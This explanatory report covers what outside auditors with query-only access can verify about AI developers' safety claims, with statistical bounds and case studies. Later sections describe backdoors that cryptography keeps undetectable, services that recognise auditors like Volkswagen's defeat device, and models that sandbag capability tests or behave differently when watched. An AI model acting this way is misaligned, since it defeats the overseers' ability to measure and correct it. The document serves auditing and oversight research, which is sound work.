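# Checking AI Developers' Safety Claims by Querying Their Models from Outside

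## Safety claims, outside auditors and query access

Companies that develop large AI models publish safety claims, which are statements about how safe those models are. A claim may concern the model's behaviour, its capabilities, the company's safety practices or the safeguards around the model. Safeguards are anything the developer adds to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. Most safety claims appear in a system card, a long document that the developer releases with a new model. An external auditor is any person or organisation outside the developer that checks a safety claim, with or without the developer's cooperation. Many external auditors have only query access, also known as black-box access, which lets them send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

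What such an auditor can establish now matters in practice, because SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic claims that the model's safeguards let any user search source code for security flaws but block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files in which most software is distributed. Anthropic draws the line there because work on binaries more often serves attackers.

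An outsider with an ordinary account could test Anthropic's safeguard against vulnerability discovery by writing a small program with a deliberate flaw, compiling it, uploading the file and asking the model to find the flaw. A refusal shows only that one request, in one wording, from one account, failed on one day. The tester can't tell whether the model itself declined or a separate filter stopped the request, or whether a cleverer wording would have worked. If the model identifies the flaw, the tester learns more, because the safeguard, on a plain reading, should have prevented that answer. Even then, Anthropic could reply that a toy program is not what it meant by vulnerability discovery. A grader (a person or, often, another AI model) has to decide whether an output counts as a failure, and two graders can disagree about the same output.

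### What each kind of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines several kinds of access an auditor can have. Query access is the most limited. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as they process an input. White-box access is full access to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. It also allows the auditor to train the model further. Outside-the-box access is access to information about the model, such as documents, training data, source code, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests.

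Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access permits:

| Technique | What the auditor does | Query | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Puts a fixed list of questions to the model | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Manual attacks | Writes prompts by hand to provoke a failure | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Transfer-based attacks | Develops an attack on another model, then tries it here | yes | yes | yes | no |
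| Gradient-free attacks | Searches for bad inputs automatically, guided by outputs alone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Probability-guided attacks | Steers that search by the model's output probabilities | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient-based and hybrid attacks | Computes which change of input would push the model towards failure | no | no | yes | no |
| Latent space attacks | Alters the activations instead of the input | no | no | yes | no |
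| Mechanistic interpretability | Traces which internal parts produce a behaviour | no | no | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further to bring out dormant abilities | no | no | yes | no |
| Review of methods, data and source code | Examines how the developer built the model | no | no | no | yes |
| Complementary evaluations | Aims new tests at gaps in the developer's own | no | no | no | yes |

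The grey-box column lists less than it could because Casper and colleagues take output probabilities as their typical case, though grey-box access comes in many degrees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, draw the boundary differently and count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. Developers can grant white-box access without handing over the model. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors run any analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

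Whatever technique they use, auditors who can only query a model can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying. Casper and colleagues note that such guesses have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on). A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than queries, but Google, when lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, ranked input/output auditing above access to source code.

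### Five types of safety claim

How much this matters depends on what the developer has claimed. The Opus 5 example is a behaviour claim, of the form "the model refuses X" or "the safeguards block X". Queries suit this type of claim best because it is about outputs, which the auditor can see.

A rate claim gives a number for a model's behaviour on a particular set of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses on OpenAI's own set of severe biology prompts. It also reports tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, in which Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both numbers can be right because the prompts and the grading differed. OpenAI graded whether a response was safe, while SecureBio counted a refusal if the system blocked the request or the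 reply failed to answer it in substance. An auditor who measured 90% on a third set of prompts would not contradict either result.

Some rates describe customers' real traffic, which an outside auditor cannot sample by querying the model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. An auditor would need Anthropic's logs to check this figure.

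A capability ceiling is a claim of the form "the model cannot do Y". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model, "with some uncertainty", below the CB-2 threshold, at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI judges that Astra does not reach the company's "High" level in AI self-improvement. Part of the evidence is a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's internal research experiments, on which Astra scored 78.05%, below the score that would have indicated High. Outsiders can't run this test, though they can build a similar one.

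A configuration claim describes what is switched on and where. OpenAI writes that a two-tier system scans messages in all conversations with Astra, using a fast classifier to pick out biological and cybersecurity topics and a second model to judge the content and block what breaks the rules. OpenAI says a separate system watches for misbehaviour by the model itself, but does not cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the company's programming interfaces. Such coverage is very hard to determine from outside, because the output is the same whether a filter ran and found nothing or was never there.

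When Fable 5's filters detect certain topics, an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's assurance that users will be told every time this happens. But according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators behind the benchmark Agents' Last Exam reported that the switch could happen mid-task and be recorded in a separate log event instead of in the response. Anthropic also kept some safeguards invisible to users and later apologised, calling the choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

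The last category is process claims, which describe what the company did or does, such as "we tested before release" or "the weights are secure". OpenAI writes that it encrypts saved copies of Astra, that it paused internal work which did not comply with its new safeguards, and that one measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Prompting the model cannot directly test any of these claims. At most, it can reveal a failure so obvious that any competent test would have caught it, which casts doubt on the testing.

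System cards mix the two types of claim, sometimes within a sentence, and their wording can mislead. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". This is a process claim about what a search found, though a reader may take it for a behaviour claim about how well the model resists attack. It would still be true if a stranger posted such a jailbreak the next day. OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra not to produce disallowed biological content is also a process claim, and would still be true if Astra produced such content. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims from 12 model developers and judged only 21% directly verifiable from the material released with them. Ambiguous wording was among the main reasons.

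### Why refuting is easier than verifying

Refuting a claim means showing that it is false, by a counterexample or a measurement. Verifying it requires positive grounds for thinking it is true, so failing to refute it is not enough.

The gap between disproving a safety claim and confirming it is widest when the claim states or implies "never". If a developer claims that its model never explains how to make a certain toxin, a single explanation disproves the claim, provided that others can reproduce it. Model outputs are partly random, and developers change models without much notice, so a screenshot is weak evidence. A useful counterexample includes the exact input, the settings, the model version, the date and the total number of attempts.

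A single counterexample cannot refute a claim about a rate. A filter that blocks 99% of attacks lets one in a hundred through, so publishing one successful attack is consistent with the claim. To refute the 99% figure, an auditor needs many requests drawn from the population the developer had in mind, and a grader who applies the same standard as the developer's grader. Developers have noticed that claims that allow for exceptions are safer to make. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work across many forbidden requests without redesign, probably exist for any model built on deep learning. Given that concession, a single jailbreak embarrasses the company without contradicting what it wrote.

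Trying to make a model fail and finding no failure verifies neither sort of claim. In one test, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted easier targets in the test infrastructure, which a well-behaved model would leave alone. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered two planted services in one unusual setting. If that caution applies to a developer with full access, it applies more strongly to an outside auditor with a few thousand queries.

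Claims that a model cannot do something are also easier to refute than to confirm. One success refutes the claim, but a failure might mean that the model lacks the skill, that the auditor prompted it badly, that it refused, or that it deliberately performed below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for reasons like these, and one result shows how much refusals can affect a score. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, so it could be above or below the expert baseline. An outside auditor who marked every refusal as wrong would have reported a ceiling below that baseline,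 which the evidence does not support.

Even a counterexample to a configuration claim is hard to interpret. Suppose a developer says a filter runs on all traffic, but a plainly dangerous answer gets through. An auditor can't tell from the output whether the filter was off or ran and misjudged the text.

### Three kinds of outsider

Two people can report "black-box" results after testing quite different things, because the term describes the interface but not the system behind it.

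A member of the public tests a model with its safeguards in place, and so sees little of the capabilities behind them. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available only to vetted people and organisations. The successors released in November keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI put biology and cybersecurity questions to Fable 5, the model refused nearly 100% of them. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the stand-in model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast customers can send requests can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result.

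Invited evaluators may get access that the public doesn't have. Charnock and colleagues count all of the following as black-box access: the model before release, versions saved partway through training, the model's raw reasoning, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse, and the ability to switch the filters off. The label is defensible because none of these exposes the model's internals. But an evaluator with a helpful-only model and no filters can investigate the upper limit of the model's capabilities, which a member of the public mostly can't. Anthropic engages external evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. OpenAI gave further access to the four private firms it asked to attack Astra's safeguards. Their interface showed blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, which OpenAI calls grey-box access. The firms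 found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is better evidence than the same result from four ordinary customers, though it relies on OpenAI's word that the system the firms tested matches the one it sells.

The regulator is the third kind of outsider. If it only sends prompts, it learns what any customer with the same interface would learn. Its advantage is that a law or agreement may also entitle it to demand other evidence, such as test results and internal documents. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain models to share their safety test results with the federal government. A government body without such a power is in the same position as an invited evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute examined Astra for traits that could help it evade monitoring, but according to OpenAI, the institute had limited testing time and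 could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. The institute made no claim about how well monitoring of Astra works overall.

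## How much a number of queries can prove

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an auditor sends a model n prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails on a fraction p of such prompts, and each prompt is an independent draw, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor rules out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. That rules out failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. The rule is familiar in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gave a complication rate of zero.

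A thousand clean queries therefore support the claim "under 0.3%" with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, an auditor would see a thousand clean queries in a row at most about one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. A single failure in the thousand would raise the upper limit to about 0.47%.

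Each tenfold tightening of the claim costs ten times as many queries. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean independent queries needed |
|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

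Most public test sets are much smaller than the lower rows require. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a result with no failures puts the failure rate below 0.57%. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass AdvBench without a failure 94.9% of the time. If it answered a million similar prompts a day, it would fail about 100 times. Kaur does not dismiss such tests, since 520 prompts are plenty to detect failures that occur 1% of the time.

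Claims that a new model is safer than an old one take more queries to check. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a published finding that OpenAI's model o1 improved on both unsafe answers and needless refusals. The public test sets, of 250 and 313 prompts, were too small to establish this, so an outsider using them could not have confirmed it. The finding stood only because of larger internal data sets.

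### What breaks the bound

The bound applies only to the population of prompts that the auditor sampled. If real users ask different things, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate they will see, because all the failures could come from prompts that the auditor would almost never sample. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This difference matters less for claims about misuse, because the real queries came from ordinary use and a test made of attacks should differ from that. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

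Developers can sample from conversations closer to those a model will have after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keeps the opening of each and has the new model write the next reply. According to a post of the same title, OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.4 and correctly predicted whether a category of behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An outside auditor doesn't have those conversations and has to rely on public collections of chats.

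Near-duplicate prompts also weaken the bound. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

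Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. This implies a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the rate per answer is what matters to users, and it can't be calculated because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad.

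An auditor who tries each request once, in one wording, can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one. An innocent-looking paraphrase of one request raised the same model's chance of answering harmfully from roughly 1 in 8 million to 28%.

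Adaptive search invalidates the bound for a different reason. Real attackers adjust each prompt based on the last answer. Auditors who do the same find more failures, but they no longer measure a failure rate. Ten successes in 500 such attempts do not establish a 2% failure rate, because the auditor chose each attempt for its chance of success and no population of users behaves like that. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automated red-teaming.

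The 3/n rule also doesn't apply when an adaptive search finds nothing. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because each prompt depends on the earlier ones. By that count, the four firms that found no severe jailbreak in OpenAI's Astra ran only a handful of trials, however many prompts they sent.

Even a few queries can provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed test that has to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. To judge how much evidence a failed campaign provides, auditors have to try the same method on a model with a known weakness. Kaur notes that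 developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method succeeds against them.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The bound also assumes that the grader flags every failure and nothing else. When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them. For example, a grader might catch 90% of failures but wrongly flag 1% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, then out of 100,000 answers it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good answers. The auditor counts 1,089 flags and reports a failure rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

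Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which matches the true rate of 0.1%. The auditor estimates the grader's two error rates by having people label a sample of answers. Lee and colleagues also widen the confidence interval to account for the uncertainty in those estimates.

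This uncertainty makes the corrected failure rate nearly useless when failures are rare, because the formula then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose people label 1,000 good answers to measure the false-flag rate. On average, the grader would flag about ten of them, but it could easily flag seven or thirteen by chance. Seven would give a corrected failure rate of 0.44%, and thirteen would give a negative one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports similar instability when the labelled sample is small.

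Reading the flagged answers is safer. Someone who reads all 1,089 can discard the 999 false alarms and keep the 90 confirmed failures, which are 0.09% of all answers. Dividing by the catch rate of 0.9 gives 0.1% again. The catch rate is still an estimate, but an error in it changes the result only slightly. If the rate were really 80%, the result would be 0.11%.

The zero-failure bound also requires a person to read the flagged answers. A grader that flags 1% of good answers will flag about ten in a thousand even if the model never fails, so the auditor can report zero failures only after a person has confirmed that every flag was a mistake. Failures the grader misses loosen the bound. If it catches 90% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(0.9n), or 0.33% for a thousand queries.

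### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate by counting failures takes about three million queries without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as too small to estimate by plain sampling. Several groups have tried to estimate such rates with fewer queries by getting more information from each query than whether the model passed or failed.

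A prompt that a model normally refuses still has some small chance of drawing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for every prompt in a small test, then use the ten highest values to forecast the chance for the worst prompt in a much larger set. They fit a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's chance by a constant factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 100. The logarithm has halved, so the method forecasts that the worst prompt in 10,000 will draw one about once in ten tries.

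When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to worry, but hardly enough to confirm a published figure. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, that users don't adapt to the model's answers, and that the extreme values follow a particular statistical pattern. Because it relies on ten of the test prompts, an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. They tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale.

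Most of their experiments also used the model's output probabilities, which many outsiders can't see. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead estimated each prompt's chance by sampling at least 100 answers. Doing that for 900 prompts would take at least 90,000 queries.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make a less safe version, sampled harmful answers from it, and then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

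Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare responses using only queries. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, explores variations on them and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, the remaining responses have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under the original random process. The program obtained estimates with as few as 200 queries, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Eshra and colleagues studied only very long and very repetitive answers, which a computer can score without a grader. Their prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

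Forecasting from a small sample works when failures range gradually from mild to severe, so that mild failures in the sample help predict worse ones outside it. It doesn't work if the model behaves perfectly on every prompt except those with some special feature, because a sample that misses those prompts contains no trend to extend.

### Hidden triggers

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) mathematically analyses a model whose output is identical to a safe model's unless the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger appears in at most a fraction ε of test prompts and at least a fraction δ of real ones, with δ larger than ε. L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. The auditor sends m queries and tries to estimate the average harm in real use.

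Srivastava begins with a passive auditor, who draws test prompts at random. Compare a safe model with one that has the trigger. In real use, their average harm differs by at least δL. In the test, all m prompts miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, and in that event the auditor sees the same answers from both models and has to give both the same estimate. One number can't be right for two models whose risks differ by δL, and its errors on the two must average at least half that gap. Srivastava's proof uses a slightly cruder step, which costs another factor of two, and concludes that on the worse of the two models the expected error is at least

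(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶) and one real prompt in ten (δ = 0.1), with L = 1, and the auditor sends 100,000 queries. The bound is 0.025 × 0.905 = 0.0226, so the auditor's estimate of average harm will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points in expectation. If no query produces a failure, the zero-failure bound is 0.003%, but the model may still fail on 10% of real prompts because that bound applies only to prompts like those in the test.

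Srivastava also calculates how many random queries an auditor needs to detect a trigger. If a fraction ε of test prompts contain the trigger, hitting it at least once with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε queries. This formula is the zero-failure bound solved for the number of queries. If one test prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, the auditor needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of hitting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. If one in a million does, a 95% chance takes about three million.

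The passive result depends entirely on the gap between ε and δ, which an auditor can sometimes close by working out which conditions to test. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test almost entirely without snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region. If an auditor thinks to test the car in snow, a few well-chosen trials will reveal what 100,000 random ones missed. The result is a sound argument against random testing on the wrong population, but not against testing by an auditor who picks queries intelligently.

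For such an auditor Srivastava has a separate theorem. It scatters the trigger across all possible inputs using a hash function, a formula that gives each input a random-looking number. Every input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, and the answers so far give no clue about the next one. However cleverly the auditor chooses, the chance of hitting a trigger in m queries is at most mε. But real users face the same scatter. On average they too meet the trigger with probability ε, not δ, so the safe and unsafe models differ in risk by only εL. The resulting bound on the auditor's error is

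(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is 0.000000225, about 100,000 times smaller than the passive bound. An auditor who sent no queries and assumed there was no trigger would be wrong by only about one in a million on average. A failure that rare could still matter if it were catastrophic and the model answered a billion prompts a day, but it is far rarer than the failures of a model that passes every test and then misbehaves on a tenth of real prompts.

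### Triggers protected by cryptography

Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap against an intelligent auditor. Each input now has two parts, x and π, and the trigger fires when f(π) = x. The function f is a trapdoor one-way function, so finding π from x is infeasible without a secret. Whoever supplies the real traffic holds the secret and attaches the right π to every x, so the trigger fires on every real input. If x is 128 bits long, an auditor's random guess succeeds about once in 10³⁸ tries, and no efficient strategy does noticeably better.

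The proof also requires that the auditor can't compute f even in the easy direction. Otherwise the auditor could pick any π, calculate f(π) and submit the matching pair. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved a similar result with digital signatures in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, although anyone can check it with a public key. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm secretly adds a signature checker, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision. The firm can then sell applicants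 tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree.

This construction is harder than Srivastava's to trigger, even for an auditor who can read the model's weights. An auditor who extracted f from the weights in Srivastava's construction could compute a matching pair and set off the trigger. An auditor who found the signature checker would know it was there but still could not forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer. They did this by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Access to the weights therefore makes backdoors like the signature checker easier to spot, but it does not guarantee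 that an auditor will find every kind.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits who could plant such a backdoor. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training data. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by the same training. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. The result does little to help an auditor with only query access, because Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a supply of known triggers. It also doesn't rule out the earlier constructions, whose builders control the weights or the randomness of training.

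The strong conclusion that no amount of clever querying can expose a dangerous model therefore applies to a developer that intends to deceive and controls how the model is built. In Srivastava's version, someone must also alter the real traffic. Srivastava says that these are worst cases and that the theorems don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. Experimenters have, however, planted simpler triggers in real language models. A dishonest developer could more easily recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently.

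## When the audited party can recognise the auditor

An auditor's results apply to other users only if the service treats the auditor the same way it treats them. A developer can deliberately treat auditors differently by using software that detects them and gives them safer answers. The difference can also arise without anyone intending it, because a model's answers sometimes depend on clues about who is asking and why.

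### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that recognised its own tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a "defeat device" in about 482,000 of them. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. According to the agency's notice of violation, the engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers runs through the scheduled speeds while its steering wheel stays still, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

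Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to drive three diesel cars with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson and colleagues reported that on the road one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within it.

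The road tests showed that Volkswagen's laboratory results didn't carry over to the road, but they did not prove that the company had cheated. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. It admitted to the defeat device only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale.

An AI service could recognise an auditor by the account name, email domain, network address or payment details, by a burst of similar prompts, or by questions from a published test set. It could then apply stricter filters to that account or send its prompts to a different model version. A developer could also train the model to do badly on capability tests it recognises, as experimenters have done.

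As an equivalent of the road test, the auditor can send the same prompts from accounts with no visible link to it. Suppose the auditor's declared account gets 25 harmful answers to 500 prompts and the unconnected accounts get 50. If the service treated all the accounts alike and the prompts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The developer still may not have intended the gap, because developers try out changes on some customers, update models without notice and restrict accounts with a suspicious history. Sending each prompt from both kinds of account within minutes, in random order, rules out some of these explanations.

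An AI developer receives every prompt an auditor sends, including the covert ones, and can look for signs that supposedly unconnected accounts are linked. Volkswagen lacked this advantage because it could not watch the university's road tests.

### The theory of manipulated audits

Several researchers have worked out how much a dishonest provider can hide from someone who sees only its answers. They mostly study models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, so their theorems apply to chatbots only by analogy.

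Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that an auditor can't tell from a single explanation whether a service is lying about its reasons. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns a customer away for a discriminatory reason but blames his shoes. The customer can't disprove this, since a club with a strict dress code would have turned him away too. Similarly, a service can justify any refusal by constructing a second model that uses only permitted information and gives the same refusal, then explaining that model instead of the real one. The proof assumes that the customer sees one decision with one explanation and can't inspect the model.

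Two customers who compare notes can detect a false explanation more easily than one customer alone. If a bouncer says he turned one away because of his shoes but let the other in wearing the same shoes, the explanation was false. But Le Merrer and Trédan find that someone looking for such contradictions has a low chance of finding one in practical settings. Many AI services also give a reason when they refuse a request, and an auditor should treat that reason as another output of the service being audited.

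A provider can also change its model after the audit. Providers sometimes change their models without meaning to deceive anyone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020 during which the algorithm changed without notice. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) look for queries that protect the audit's result against such changes. Their auditor estimates a model's demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. After the audit, the provider may switch to any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. A set of queries is manipulation-proof if all of those models have nearly the same difference in approval rates.

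Yan and Zhang give a procedure for choosing such queries that no other deterministic procedure can beat, and a randomised one with comparable guarantees. These guarantees depend heavily on the assumption that the auditor knows which family of models the provider is choosing from. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, and the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some income but doesn't know the cut-off. The auditor asks about the applicant with the middle income, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. About ten queries locate the cut-off. Those answers determine the outcomes of the other 990 applicants, so the lender can't change anyone's outcome without contradicting itself.

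Godinot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that this advantage vanishes if the provider's models are flexible enough to fit any data. No method of choosing queries then beats random choice, because the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the next. After ten random queries, the lender could still approve everyone left in one group and refuse everyone left in the other, or the reverse, so the answers rule out only 1% of the range in which the difference could lie. In the paper's experiments on common types of model, audits became easier to manipulate as the models became more flexible.

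Large language models are extremely flexible, and developers can put any code they like around them, so auditors shouldn't expect a clever choice of prompts to show how a model will answer other prompts. Yan and Zhang also assume that the provider has to keep giving the answers it gave in the audit, but an AI service that recognises accounts can give the auditor one answer and everybody else another. Auditors can test for this by repeating the question from an unconnected account.

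An auditor who already knows some of the right answers is better able to detect manipulation. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who holds records of real cases with their true outcomes. A lender that doctors its answers to look fair will get some of those cases wrong. Suppose honest models agree with the records 90% of the time. If a lender reverses its correct answers for one applicant in ten, agreement falls to 80%, and the auditor can flag it. The records have to be secret, because a lender that has seen them can produce answers that look both accurate and fair. Even with secret records, the auditor will miss a small manipulation, because it is indistinguishable from ordinary error.

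Auditors of AI services could adapt this idea by including harmless requests in their tests. A service that becomes stricter when it detects an auditor will probably refuse more of these too. An auditor who knows how often the service refuses harmless requests from ordinary users could then notice the difference.

### Models that respond to who is asking

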